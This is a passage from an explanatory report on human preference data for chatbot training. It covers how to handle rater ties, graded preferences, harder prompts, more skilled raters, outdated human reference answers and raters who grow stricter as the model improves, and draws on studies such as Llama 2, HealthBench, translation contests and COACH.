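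### Why ties increase

Ties may increase because the model now gives consistently good answers, which would be the best explanation to find. But they can also increase because the prompts have become so hard that raters can't tell which answer is right, or because raters are tired or less skilled than the earlier ones. Raters' standards may also have moved, so that they now want a bigger difference before they call one answer better.

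A team can tell these causes apart by adding two kinds of item to each batch. The first is old pairs in which early raters found one answer clearly better, such as a good wedding toast and one that names the wrong groom. The second is new answers from the current models to a fixed set of early prompts.

| Cause of the extra ties | Old, clearly unequal pairs | New answers to old prompts |
|---|---|---|
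| Answers have converged | Same winner, same strength of preference | More ties than before |
| Prompts are harder | Same winner, same strength of preference | No more ties than before |
| Raters are tired or less skilled | Raters pick the worse answer more often | Probably more ties |
| Raters' standard has moved | Same winner, weaker preference | More ties than before |

If raters initially picked the better answer in 95% of the old pairs, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 140 judgments per round. If most mistakes come late in the day, the raters are probably tired. If most come from recent hires, the team can have experienced raters judge the same pairs to see whether they do better.

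Answers can become hard to tell apart for several reasons at once, and ratings on old prompts can be misleading. Once a model writes a good toast every time, raters will see ties on simple requests for toasts even if they can still tell the models apart on harder ones.

Concept change could also reduce ties, if raters start to call modest differences "much better". They would then give the old pairs stronger labels than before, and the number of ties would understate how far the answers had converged. Ties increased at Meta anyway, so either this effect was small or something else outweighed it.

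Even if the checks point to convergence, they show only that these raters can't see a difference at their usual speed, and more careful raters might see one.

### Keeping ties as a third outcome

Meta made annotators choose even when they were unsure. A team can instead let raters call a tie, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives no probability for a tie. Statisticians have been adding ties to models of this kind since Glenn and David's work in 1960, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026).

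Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, adds a threshold η:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B − η)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(r_B − r_A − η)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) interprets η as the difference below which a judge can't tell two competitors apart. When η is 0, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

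P(tie) = ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

The ratio of A's wins to B's wins stays the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The added number, ν, describes how common ties are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different values suit different contexts. A new collection round may be such a context, so a team should estimate ν or η separately for each round.

Both versions predict fewer ties as the gap in reward between two answers grows, but the tie rate falls faster in Rao and Kupper's version than in Davidson's. If answers with equal reward tie a third of the time, then at a gap of 2, Rao and Kupper's version predicts ties 15% of the time and Davidson's predicts them 24% of the time.

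When ties are common, how they are handled can change the result a lot. Suppose A wins 250 of 1,000 comparisons, B wins 150 and the other 600 are ties.

| Treatment of ties | Estimated gap in reward |
|---|---|
| Drop them, or fit Davidson's version | 0.51 |
| Fit Rao and Kupper's version | 0.32 |
| Count each as half a win and half a loss | 0.20 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each answer is a common shortcut, according to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which recommends a model with an explicit tie outcome instead.

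If raters become more reluctant to name a winner, dropping ties can make the better model seem to pull ahead when neither model has changed. Suppose Rao and Kupper's version is right, the gap between two models is 1, and equal answers at first tie a third of the time but later tie half the time. Ties between these two models then rise from 27% to 42%, and the better model's share of the remaining comparisons rises from 79% to 81%.

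Forcing a choice creates a different problem, because a rater who sees no difference in quality may pick the longer toast or the one with neater formatting. If many raters do this, the reward model learns to value length or formatting. If they choose at random instead, the labels average out, but the team has paid for judgments that contain almost no information.

Ties can also be useful for training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so that when raters call a tie, training encourages the model to assign the two answers about equal value. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties, but it used no real human preference data with ties because such data is expensive to collect. So it is still uncertain how much a team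 would gain from paying raters for tie labels.

### Grading the strength of a preference

Instead of offering a tie option, a team can ask raters how much better the chosen answer is and use their ratings to decide which pairs to train on. For Llama 3, Meta had annotators choose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better", then trained on pairs with the top two labels and discarded the rest.

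This filter removes most of the guesses, but it becomes expensive as the answers grow more alike. If 60% of pairs fall into the discarded levels, each usable pair costs 2.5 times as much as a single comparison, and at 80% it costs five times as much. At least 56% of the safety pairs in Meta's earlier test would have failed this filter.

For Llama 2, Meta kept every pair and used the labels to set a margin, which the training penalty subtracts from the gap in reward:

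penalty = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest label, so the reward model had to score clearly unequal answers further apart. *Llama 2* reports that adding these margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.4% and overall accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Tripling the margins gave 80.7% and 62.9%, respectively. The gains were small, and the margins also pushed the reward model's scores toward extremes.

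If raters start to call smaller differences "better", more near-ties pass Meta's filter, and the margin separates answers that are almost equal.

Meta also had Llama 3 annotators improve some of the answers they preferred, either by editing them or by telling the model what to fix. This produced a ranking of three answers, with the edited one on top. The edited answer is clearly better even when the original two were hard to tell apart, but producing it takes more of the annotator's time.

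### Harder prompts

In a paper subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", Kocmi and colleagues used a model to select news, speech and social media posts that are hard to translate. The model predicts difficulty from the source text alone. They kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty and removed garbled ones by hand.

They then saved money by having people judge only the half of the source material whose translations differed most, as measured by overlapping strings of characters. A chatbot team could similarly skip prompts to which both models give nearly the same answer.

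There is some sign that choosing difficult texts worked, because literary texts, which were not selected for difficulty, got the highest scores. But Kocmi and colleagues suggest that those scores may also be high because annotators who look for errors can give a high score to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. The contest also had no easy version of the same test, so we can't tell how much better the hard version separated the systems.

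Using harder prompts could reduce the number of comparisons needed to detect an improvement. Suppose two models are equally good on 80% of users' prompts, and the newer one wins 65% of comparisons on the remaining, harder prompts. Over all prompts, it wins 53%. Detecting that the newer model is better takes about 2,200 comparisons on a sample of all prompts but only 85 on the hard ones. However, the 65% win rate applies only to the hard prompts, and most users would hardly notice the improvement.

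Hard prompts can also cause ties if raters can't judge the answers. A useful prompt is therefore difficult for the model, but its answers are easy for a rater to check. For example, the prompt could ask for a wedding toast that takes under a minute to read, mentions the bride's grandmother and avoids the divorce of the bride's parents.

### More careful raters

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested whether better raters could tell apart translations that the usual annotators couldn't. They used English-to-Russian translations from the same contest's 2024 edition, produced by the seven top-rated systems and a human translator.

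They compared the original annotations with two new sets. Native Russian speakers with advanced English produced the first set using the contest's own protocol, error span annotation. Thirteen professional translators produced the second using a new protocol called RATE, in which they assigned each error a category and a severity from 1 to 5, then scored accuracy and fluency separately.

In this table, a group is a set of systems whose scores don't differ significantly, so more groups means raters separated the systems better.

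| | Original contest annotation | Contest protocol, new raters | RATE, professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups among the 8 systems, by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups among the 8 systems, by weighted error count | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The original annotation put seven of the eight systems in one group by overall score. A team reading that result would have concluded that those seven were about equally good.

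Most of the improvement in overall scores came without RATE. The new raters used nearly the same protocol as the original annotators, with some extra examples of errors, and they separated six groups instead of two. They also took over four times as long. The professional translators separated seven groups, but they took about 2.6 times as long as the new raters and earned twice the hourly wage, so each judgment cost about five times as much.

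Popov and colleagues couldn't afford to have the same people use every protocol, so they can't separate the effect of RATE from the translators' skill. Adding more raters of the same kind didn't help, since the number of groups stayed the same when three of the new raters judged each segment instead of one.

Separating the systems into more groups also doesn't prove that the raters ranked them correctly, because raters who consistently favor one style will separate systems too. The professional translators' ratings have some support, since they marked 90% of the errors that the original annotators had found, while the original annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found. The translators mostly found additional errors instead of contradicting the earlier ones. But they also marked much more text, so some overlap is likely by chance.

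A chatbot team can calculate when slower raters are worth using. Suppose quick raters prefer the better model 55% of the time, so the team needs about 780 comparisons. Raters who take 11 times as long, as the translators did compared with the original annotators, could make only about 70 comparisons in the same time. That is enough if they prefer the better model at least 66% of the time. If they also cost more per hour, they would have to prefer it even more often. A trial on a few dozen tied pairs would give a rough idea of whether careful raters see any difference.

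### Noise or taste

When raters split 55 to 45 between two toasts, they may all be nearly indifferent and choosing almost at random, or 55% may reliably prefer the funny toast and 45% the sentimental one. Collecting more comparisons will eventually show which toast is slightly better if the split is noise, but will only measure the size of the majority if it reflects taste.

A single round of judgments can't distinguish raters who choose almost at random from raters who have firm but differing tastes. In both cases, two randomly chosen raters agree about 50.5% of the time. The two cases differ when the same raters judge the pair again after forgetting their first choice. Raters choosing almost at random will repeat their choice about half the time, while raters with firm tastes will nearly always repeat it. With 100 repeated judgments, the standard error of the repeat rate is at most 5 percentage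 points, so these extremes are easy to tell apart.

Real raters seem to fall in between. In the small study of chatbots with memory, people repeated only 59% of their slight preferences, which suggests that most of the variation in close comparisons is noise. But in the study that showed translators several texts at once, the scores of people who saw one translation at a time differed about twice as much from other people's scores as from their own earlier scores. So people differ from each other in stable ways, though some of that difference is in how harshly they score, which cancels when one person compares two answers.

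Some apparent noise is also predictable. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data. With the text alone, every model had a ROC-AUC below 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The best reached 0.84 once the researchers added the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt.

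Those features helped, so what the first models missed was not all random. But this isn't evidence that raters' tastes differ, because most raters may share the pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. An answer's length is also already in its text, so the first models may have failed to use it.

The RATE scores show how differences in taste could produce a near-tie. GPT-4's translations scored 78.1 for accuracy and 74.8 for fluency. Translations from Yandex, where most of the researchers work, scored 73.9 and 82.8. If accuracy and fluency count equally, the two systems are less than 2 points apart. Readers who give accuracy more than about 65% of the weight would prefer GPT-4, and other readers would prefer Yandex. Asking about accuracy and fluency separately reveals larger differences, of about 4 and 8 points.

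If raters' tastes differ enough, their majority preferences may not form a single order. A majority could prefer a funny toast to a sentimental one, the sentimental one to a short one, and the short one to the funny one. Bradley-Terry and Davidson's version can't represent this cycle, because they give each answer a single reward. According to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, forcing such preferences into one order can make rankings unstable or distorted.

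If raters disagree with each other but each keeps the same preference, the team should recruit raters who resemble its users, since the majority depends on who is in the pool. It should also consider letting users choose a style. If raters keep reversing themselves on a pair even when they have plenty of time, the team should count the pair as a tie and spend its money on other prompts.

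## When human-written reference answers are no longer the best ones

A reference answer is a human-written answer that a team uses to train its model or to judge the model's answers. At the start of a project, the references are usually better than anything the model can write. Later, the model may write better wedding toasts, for example, than the people hired to write the references.

Reference answers have three uses. The model learns by imitating them. The team treats them as the upper limit on quality, and says the model has reached human quality when raters like its answers just as much. The team also measures every version of the model against the same references, so that results from March can be compared with results from May.

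Once the model is better than the writers, training it to imitate their answers teaches it their mistakes, and matching those answers is too low a target. The references still work for a while as a fixed baseline for measuring progress, but once the model wins nearly every comparison, detecting further improvement takes far more of them.

The evidence on imitation comes from language-model training, while the evidence on when models overtake human writers comes mostly from translation, with some from summarization and one study of medical advice.

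### What a model can learn by imitation

Meta's team stopped collecting human-written examples for *Llama 2* after 27,540. They had compared 180 examples with the trained model's own answers and were surprised to find that the model was often competitive with the writers, so they put more annotation effort into having people compare model answers. The check was small, and they report no score for it.

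Even good annotators write unevenly, so a model trained to imitate them also learns from their weak answers, and it can't become a better writer than the best of them. Training on comparisons doesn't have this limit, because people can recognize a better answer than they could have written, just as they can judge a painting without being able to paint.

Earlier work on summarization supports this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked raters to compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written. Raters preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when the model was trained on human comparisons, and 43% of the time when it was ten times as large but trained only to imitate human summaries. Reddit users write these summaries casually, so a professional editor's summaries would have been harder to beat.

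Imitation is less limited than Meta's explanation suggests, though. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, trained large models on answers from much smaller ones, which often made mistakes. The tasks were math word problems, database queries and following instructions safely. The large models consistently did better than the small ones they learned from, presumably because they had already learned more from their original training on text. They still did much worse than the same models trained on correct examples, because they also learned to copy the mistakes.

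### When the comparisons are unreliable too

Ye and colleagues found that comparisons may not fix those mistakes if the judge is also unreliable. They had a small model pick the better of two answers from the large one, then trained the large model on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Several rounds of this brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse.

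On the math problems, DPO did help when the judge always picked the better answer, so the unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem. DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the model learned the judge's errors, and when it was strong, the model couldn't change enough to unlearn the bad examples.

Ye and colleagues got better results by using the comparisons to repair the examples, a method they call iterative label refinement. They split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each. Each model answers the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so it can't repeat a memorized answer. The judge compares each new answer with the existing example, and the better one stays in the data. At most 15% of the examples change in a round. A fresh model trains on the repaired set, and the process repeats.

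This beat DPO in all four tested combinations of task and model size. The judge's comparisons were necessary, because replacing the same share of examples without them made the model worse.

Ye and colleagues write that the data improves as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are better than the old ones at least half the time. Otherwise the requirement is stricter. Let q be the share of new answers that are really better, and a the chance that the judge picks the better answer. If a good replacement helps as much as a bad one hurts, the data improves only when

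q × a > (1 − q) × (1 − a), which simplifies to q + a > 1

Suppose a team has 1,000 examples and raters who pick the better answer 60% of the time. If the new answer is better in 60% of the examples, the raters make 360 good replacements and 160 bad ones. If it is better in only 30%, they make 180 good replacements and 280 bad ones. A team therefore needs more accurate raters when its existing answers are already good, either because skilled writers wrote them or because the team has already repaired them a few times.

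Ye and colleagues also tried the method with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write an answer to each of 1,000 instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, but described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker replaced that answer with the model's correct explanation.

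Refining the examples again improved the model more than DPO did over two rounds. Workers chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time, though less often in the second round. The results looked most like the simulations with bad examples and good comparisons, which suggests that people under time pressure can judge answers better than they write them. That supports Meta's argument, but a two-minute limit differs from a task beyond the writer's ability, and people may find very hard tasks about as difficult to judge as to do.

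The experiment also tested only DPO. Ye and colleagues say others should check whether the result holds for training with a separate reward model, which is how Meta trained Llama 2. Meta's comparisons did improve its model, perhaps because its raters were more reliable than a small model or a hurried worker.

### Doctors who could no longer improve the answer

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) includes a direct test of whether experts can still improve on a model. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. For each of 5,000 health conversations, physicians listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A language model then checked answers against the list, and each answer's score was the share of the maximum points it earned.

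OpenAI also asked physicians to write the best answers they could. One group worked without any AI answers. A second group could look at answers from the company's September 2024 models and improve on them, and a third could do the same with answers from its April 2025 models.

The physicians who worked alone scored lower than the models. By the same measure, those who started from the September 2024 answers improved them, but those who started from the April 2025 answers, written about seven months later, did not.

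That could mean the newer answers left little room for improvement. But the physicians may also have trusted those answers and edited them lightly, or the grading model may have failed to detect the value of their edits. To find out, a team could have other physicians compare the edited and unedited answers without knowing which is which.

The comparison with physicians who worked alone is probably less fair to them. Doctors don't usually type long answers to strangers, and scoring against a list of desirable points favors thorough answers. A doctor who asks one good question and waits for the reply might give better care than the score suggests.

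Physicians also wrote the lists, so as a group they could say what a good answer contains even though their own answers often left it out. This is another sign that people can judge answers they wouldn't have written, although the physicians who wrote the lists may have had more time to think about each conversation.

### Translation, where it depends on the language

Machine translation has the longest record of people rating human and machine output together, because the organizers of an annual contest include a human translation among the systems. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines the contest's most detailed evaluations, in which annotators mark and categorize every error. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of the three pairs, ranking second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English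 to Spanish. English to German had two human translations, which ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

Kim and colleagues compare ranks because scores from different years aren't comparable. But a human translation ranks lower when more good systems enter.

The 2025 contest covered more languages and used harder texts. Kocmi and colleagues found that no system was significantly better than the human translation for six of 15 language pairs. The table shows average scores for eight of the 15 pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

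| Language pair | Human translation | Best system | Systems with a higher average than the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 0 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 0 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 6 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9 |
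| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 10 |

The human translator scored nearly ten points above every system in Icelandic but below ten systems in Chinese. The human lead in Icelandic and Estonian may exist because models have far less online text to learn from in those languages, though one system beat the human translation in Bhojpuri, which also has little text online.

The quality of a human translation also depends on the translator's skill and how much time they had. In the data Kim and colleagues examined, 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and colleagues used professional translators, but note that nobody edited the translations as carefully as a publisher would edit a novel. They add that the annotators' taste in style or vocabulary may also have affected the results.

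Whether the human reference is still the best answer can also depend on what raters are judging. When Popov and colleagues collected separate accuracy and fluency scores for English-to-Russian translation, two systems beat the human translation on accuracy, but none beat it on fluency.

A chatbot team should therefore expect its model to overtake its writers on some kinds of prompt long before others. It might already write better summaries than they do but worse jokes. If the team simply declared that the model had reached human level, it would overlook these differences and might throw away good human-written examples along with the outdated ones.

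### Why win rates flatten

Suppose raters compare each new version's answers with the same fixed references. When the gap in reward between the model's answers and the references grows from 0 to 1, the model's win rate rises from 50% to 73%. An equally large improvement, from 3 to 4, raises the win rate only from 95% to 98%.

The number of comparisons needed to detect an improvement rises quickly as the improvement gets smaller. The table shows how many comparisons with the references each of two versions needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5 improvement in the newer one. It assumes independent judgments and the usual 5% significance level.

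| Older version's lead over the references | Its win rate | Newer version's win rate | Comparisons needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 250 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 360 |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 730 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1,800 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 4,600 |

At a lead of 3, the team needs about 3,600 comparisons in total. If raters compared the two versions directly, the newer one would win 62% of the time, and about 130 comparisons would be enough.

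Careless mistakes make this worse. Suppose a rater misreads or misclicks on 4% of comparisons and in effect picks at random. Half of those picks go to the reference, so even a perfect model wins only 98% of the time. If the model's true lead grows from 4 to 5, its win rate goes from 96.3% to 97.4%. A team that applies the formula without allowing for mistakes will estimate that the lead grew from about 3.3 to 3.6 and may conclude that training has nearly stopped working.

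The average win rate against the references can also level off on some kinds of prompts while remaining useful on others. If the model beats the references 99% of the time on summaries but 60% of the time on jokes, the team should keep comparing its jokes with the human-written ones and find something else to compare its summaries with.

### References that contain mistakes

Some teams use a reference as an answer key and score the model by how closely its answer matches. This is riskier than having raters compare the two answers, because a model that corrects a mistake in the reference can lose points for the correction.

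Kim and colleagues tested automatic translation metrics by putting errors into human references. In one test, a language model replaced names in the reference with other names. When it replaced only a few, two of the best metrics scored the same translation higher against the altered reference than against the correct one in 30% and 38% of cases.

This result may overstate the problem. A simpler metric, which counts matching strings of characters, gave higher scores in 98% of cases when the references had the wrong names, by an average of 43 points. Changing a name shouldn't make a reference match a correct translation that much better, so the language model may have changed other wording too. The effect on rankings was also modest. When Kim and colleagues used the corrupted references to rank nine translation systems with the two better metrics, only one to three of the 36 pairs changed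 order.

Still, a team should show the human or model doing the scoring the user's prompt as well as the reference. It should also check the references the model most often loses to, since some of those losses may be due to flaws in the reference.

### A ladder of older models

The most direct replacement for human-written references is a saved set of answers from an earlier version of the model. If the team links each newer set to the one before it, every set can be traced back to the original human answers.

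Suppose the current version is 6 units above the human references. If raters compare the two directly 1,000 times, the model will lose only two or three times, and the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.64. If the team puts two older versions in between, with a gap of 2 units at each step, and splits the same 1,000 comparisons among the three steps, the standard error falls to about 0.29. Adding more steps doesn't help, because each step adds its own error. With six steps of 1 unit each, the standard error rises to 0.43.

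For a fixed number of comparisons, the most efficient step is a gap of about 2.4, where the newer version wins 92% of the time. Because careless mistakes distort high win rates most, a team would be safer adding a new step when the win rate reaches about 85%.

A ladder shows that raters judge each version better than the last, but it reveals little about faults that all the versions share. If every version invents sources and raters don't check them, no version will lose a comparison because of it. Careful human answers to the same prompts might make the fault easier to notice. Saved answers can also start to look dated, for the same reasons anchor items do.

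### Rubrics

A team can also replace the reference with a rubric, as OpenAI did for medical advice. A rubric for the painkiller question might require the answer to give the correct maximum dose, ask for the child's weight and say when to call a doctor. The rubric's writer only has to know what a good answer needs, and doesn't have to write a better one than the model can.

However, a rubric rewards only what its writer thought of. If the model points out that two of the child's medicines contain the same ingredient, and no item mentions this, the answer earns nothing extra. Once the model satisfies every item, its score also can't rise any further. The team then has to write harder items, and scores on the new rubric aren't comparable with scores on the old one unless the team uses both for at least one round.

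Rubrics stop being a fair measure if the model trains on them. Kocmi and colleagues describe a similar problem in translation. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained on signals from two automatic metrics, ranked first in the automatic evaluation for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Kocmi and colleagues think this training may explain the difference. A team should therefore keep some rubric items out of training and use them only for measurement.

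### Edited model answers

People may still be able to improve an answer they couldn't have written from scratch. For this reason, Kim and colleagues used human-edited translations as their clean references, though they acknowledged that some errors remained. An edited answer can serve as a training example or as a reference for judging other answers.

Because the editor starts from the model's answer, they will probably keep its structure, tone and less obvious mistakes, which is a form of anchoring bias. Scoring models by how closely their answers match the edited one will also favor the model that wrote the draft.

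The physicians' results suggest that editing also stops helping once the model is good enough. A team can check for this by having other raters compare each edited answer with the original, and can keep only the edits those raters prefer. When the raters prefer the edited answer about half the time, the editors are changing answers without improving them on average.

A team may not need people to write or edit training examples at all. Meta's researchers had Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt, then trained it to imitate the one with the highest reward. At first they used only answers from the most recent version, and the third version became worse at some things, such as writing poems that rhyme. They report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but they give no figures.

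This method depends on the reward model correctly identifying the best answer. If it has learned to score long answers higher, the new examples will be long, and the next version will imitate them. Having people compare a sample of the old and new examples would catch this before the next round of training.

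## Deciding whether a rising standard should be corrected

A team should sometimes let its raters become stricter as the model improves, because a fixed standard can stop rewarding further improvement. A piano teacher who gave full marks for the same simple tune every week would give the student no reason to learn a harder one.

A rising standard does little harm, and may help, when developers use the ratings only to train the model toward the better of its current answers. It causes trouble when they compare ratings from different months or use them to decide whether a model is safe to release.

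The evidence that people adjust their feedback to the learner comes from experiments with virtual dogs, video-game players and a small robot, not language models. The argument that uniform strictness is harmless is mathematical, so it applies to chatbots wherever its assumptions hold.

### One step, three reactions

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on how well the learner currently performs. The paper calls such feedback policy-dependent because a learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

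Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without touching any green squares. After each step, they rewarded or punished the dog by moving a slider. The slider's labels included praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, and the experimenters recorded each response as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

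The experimenters scripted all three of the dog's walks, so it never learned anything. On the third walk, every group saw the dog take a detour that avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On the first two walks, one group saw a "bad" dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog take the same detour, and the last saw a "good" dog take the shortest safe route. Participants knew their dog's label in advance.

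The table shows the feedback on the first step of the third walk, which was the same step in all three groups.

| The dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| The detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The first group differed significantly from each of the others, but the others did not differ significantly from each other. The paper does not report how many people took part. Responses varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

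The experiment can't show why people reacted this way. They may have been encouraging a dog that was making progress, as a teacher would, or the detour may have looked good because it followed two bad walks (a contrast effect). A team could ask raters not to reward progress, but the experiments with colored dots suggest that asking wouldn't stop a contrast effect.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

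A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q is the total reward the learner can expect from taking that action and then acting as usual, and V is the average of Q over the actions it normally takes. If a chatbot writes one answer to each prompt, s is the prompt, Q is the quality of the answer, and V is the average quality of the model's answers to that prompt.

Suppose a model can write a rambling toast of quality 2, a generic one of quality 4, or a personal one of quality 6. The table shows each toast's advantage as the model improves.

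| Share of rambling, generic and personal toasts | Average quality (V) | Rambling | Generic | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 2.4 | −0.4 | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 0%, 20%, 80% | 5.6 | −3.6 | −1.6 | +0.4 |

The generic toast earns praise at first, then nothing, then criticism, although its quality stays at 4. MacGlashan and colleagues derive this pattern for the general case and point out that animal trainers use it on purpose, rewarding a halfway step until the animal has mastered it and then requiring more. Praise for the personal toast also fades as the model adopts it, which saves the trainer effort.

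The dog experiment only partly fits this. A dog that takes the detour every time is doing what it usually does, so the detour's advantage is zero, but people gave that dog the most negative feedback on average. They seem to have judged it against the best route as well as its own habits, or perhaps they had lost patience after punishing the same mistake twice.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). After each action, it changes the learner's parameters by

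change = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the person's feedback, α is a step size, and π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s. The symbol ∇π(s, a) stands for the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, negative feedback moves them the other way, and zero leaves them alone. Dividing by π stops common actions from getting more weight just because people rate them more often.

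In tests on a simulated grid with a simulated trainer, COACH learned better than the other algorithms when the trainer's feedback was exactly the advantage. The main alternative, an earlier algorithm called TAMER that treats feedback as a fixed measure of how good an action is, failed to improve at all in 29% of 99 runs. When the trainer instead gave fixed rewards for correct actions, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. These results mostly confirm that each algorithm works with the feedback it was designed for, and they aren't evidence of how people give feedback.

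The robot trials show what can go wrong when a learner treats fading praise as a lower rating of its behavior. One of the researchers rewarded a TAMER-trained robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the researcher gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

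Suppose TAMER's estimate for staying still is 10 and its estimate for driving forward is 6. A reward of 1 is praise, but TAMER treats it as a measurement of the action's value and lowers its estimate for staying still toward 1. Once that estimate drops below 6, the robot drives. With COACH, any positive reward makes staying still more likely.

Training a reward model to predict scores out of 7 relies on the same assumption as TAMER. If raters give a toast a 5 in March and an identical one a 4 in May, the model treats the 4 as evidence that the toast is worse than the 5 suggested.

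Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH algorithm ignores how much the task discounts later rewards, so it can settle on a worse policy than it should. They proved that a corrected version converges whether people's feedback is a reward for each step, a judgment of right or wrong, or an advantage. The flaw hardly matters for a chatbot that gets one rating per answer, because there are no later steps to discount. The proofs also assume that the person sticks to one kind of feedback, so they don't cover a rater who starts out judging against a fixed standard and ends up judging against the model's recent answers.

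### Feedback that thins out

Earlier researchers noticed that people give less feedback as a learner improves. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Isbell and Shelton found users' rewards fell exponentially as their agents got better. MacGlashan and colleagues list several other cases where trainers gave less feedback over time, but note that the trainers may just have been tired.

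Knox, Glass and colleagues provide some evidence in *How humans teach agents* that tiredness is not the whole explanation. University of Texas students trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. In one version, the agent chose moves it rated as worse whenever a student's feedback became less frequent, and students gave more feedback overall. Tired trainers would have had less reason to respond. It was unclear whether the extra feedback improved the agent's play.

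Knox and colleagues also compared 27 students who knew they were teaching the agent with 30 who believed they were critiquing a recording. The researchers had expected the teachers to give less feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, but the two groups gave feedback about equally often. A chatbot team therefore can't count on preventing these effects by telling raters they are only evaluating the model.

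Paid raters have to score every answer, so if the same tendency affects them, it will appear as lower scores rather than as silence.

Ramesh and colleagues tested scores directly in six experiments with 900 online participants. In the main experiments, each person watched a recording of an agent playing an Atari video game, rated it from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"), then rated a second recording of a moderately good agent. In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people who had first seen a much stronger agent rated the moderate one lower than a control group did, and people who had first seen a beginner rated it higher.

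The effect was large enough to matter. A randomly chosen person who had seen the stronger agent would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group only about 35% of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

When participants could see the game score in a further test with Pong, the drop in ratings after a strong agent was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), though ratings still rose after a weak one. This hints that giving raters something objective to check may partly steady their ratings.

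Ramesh and colleagues did not find an effect in every test. When they varied how far through training the second agent was, what people had seen first affected their ratings at 40% and 60% of the way through, but not at 80%. They call these findings preliminary. The agent at 80% may have played so well that people had little room on a 5-point scale to rate it higher, and little reason to rate it lower than an expert. If that is right, raters might also stop getting stricter once a chatbot is consistently very good, but nobody has tested this over a long period of data collection.

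### Why a uniformly stricter rater does no harm within a round

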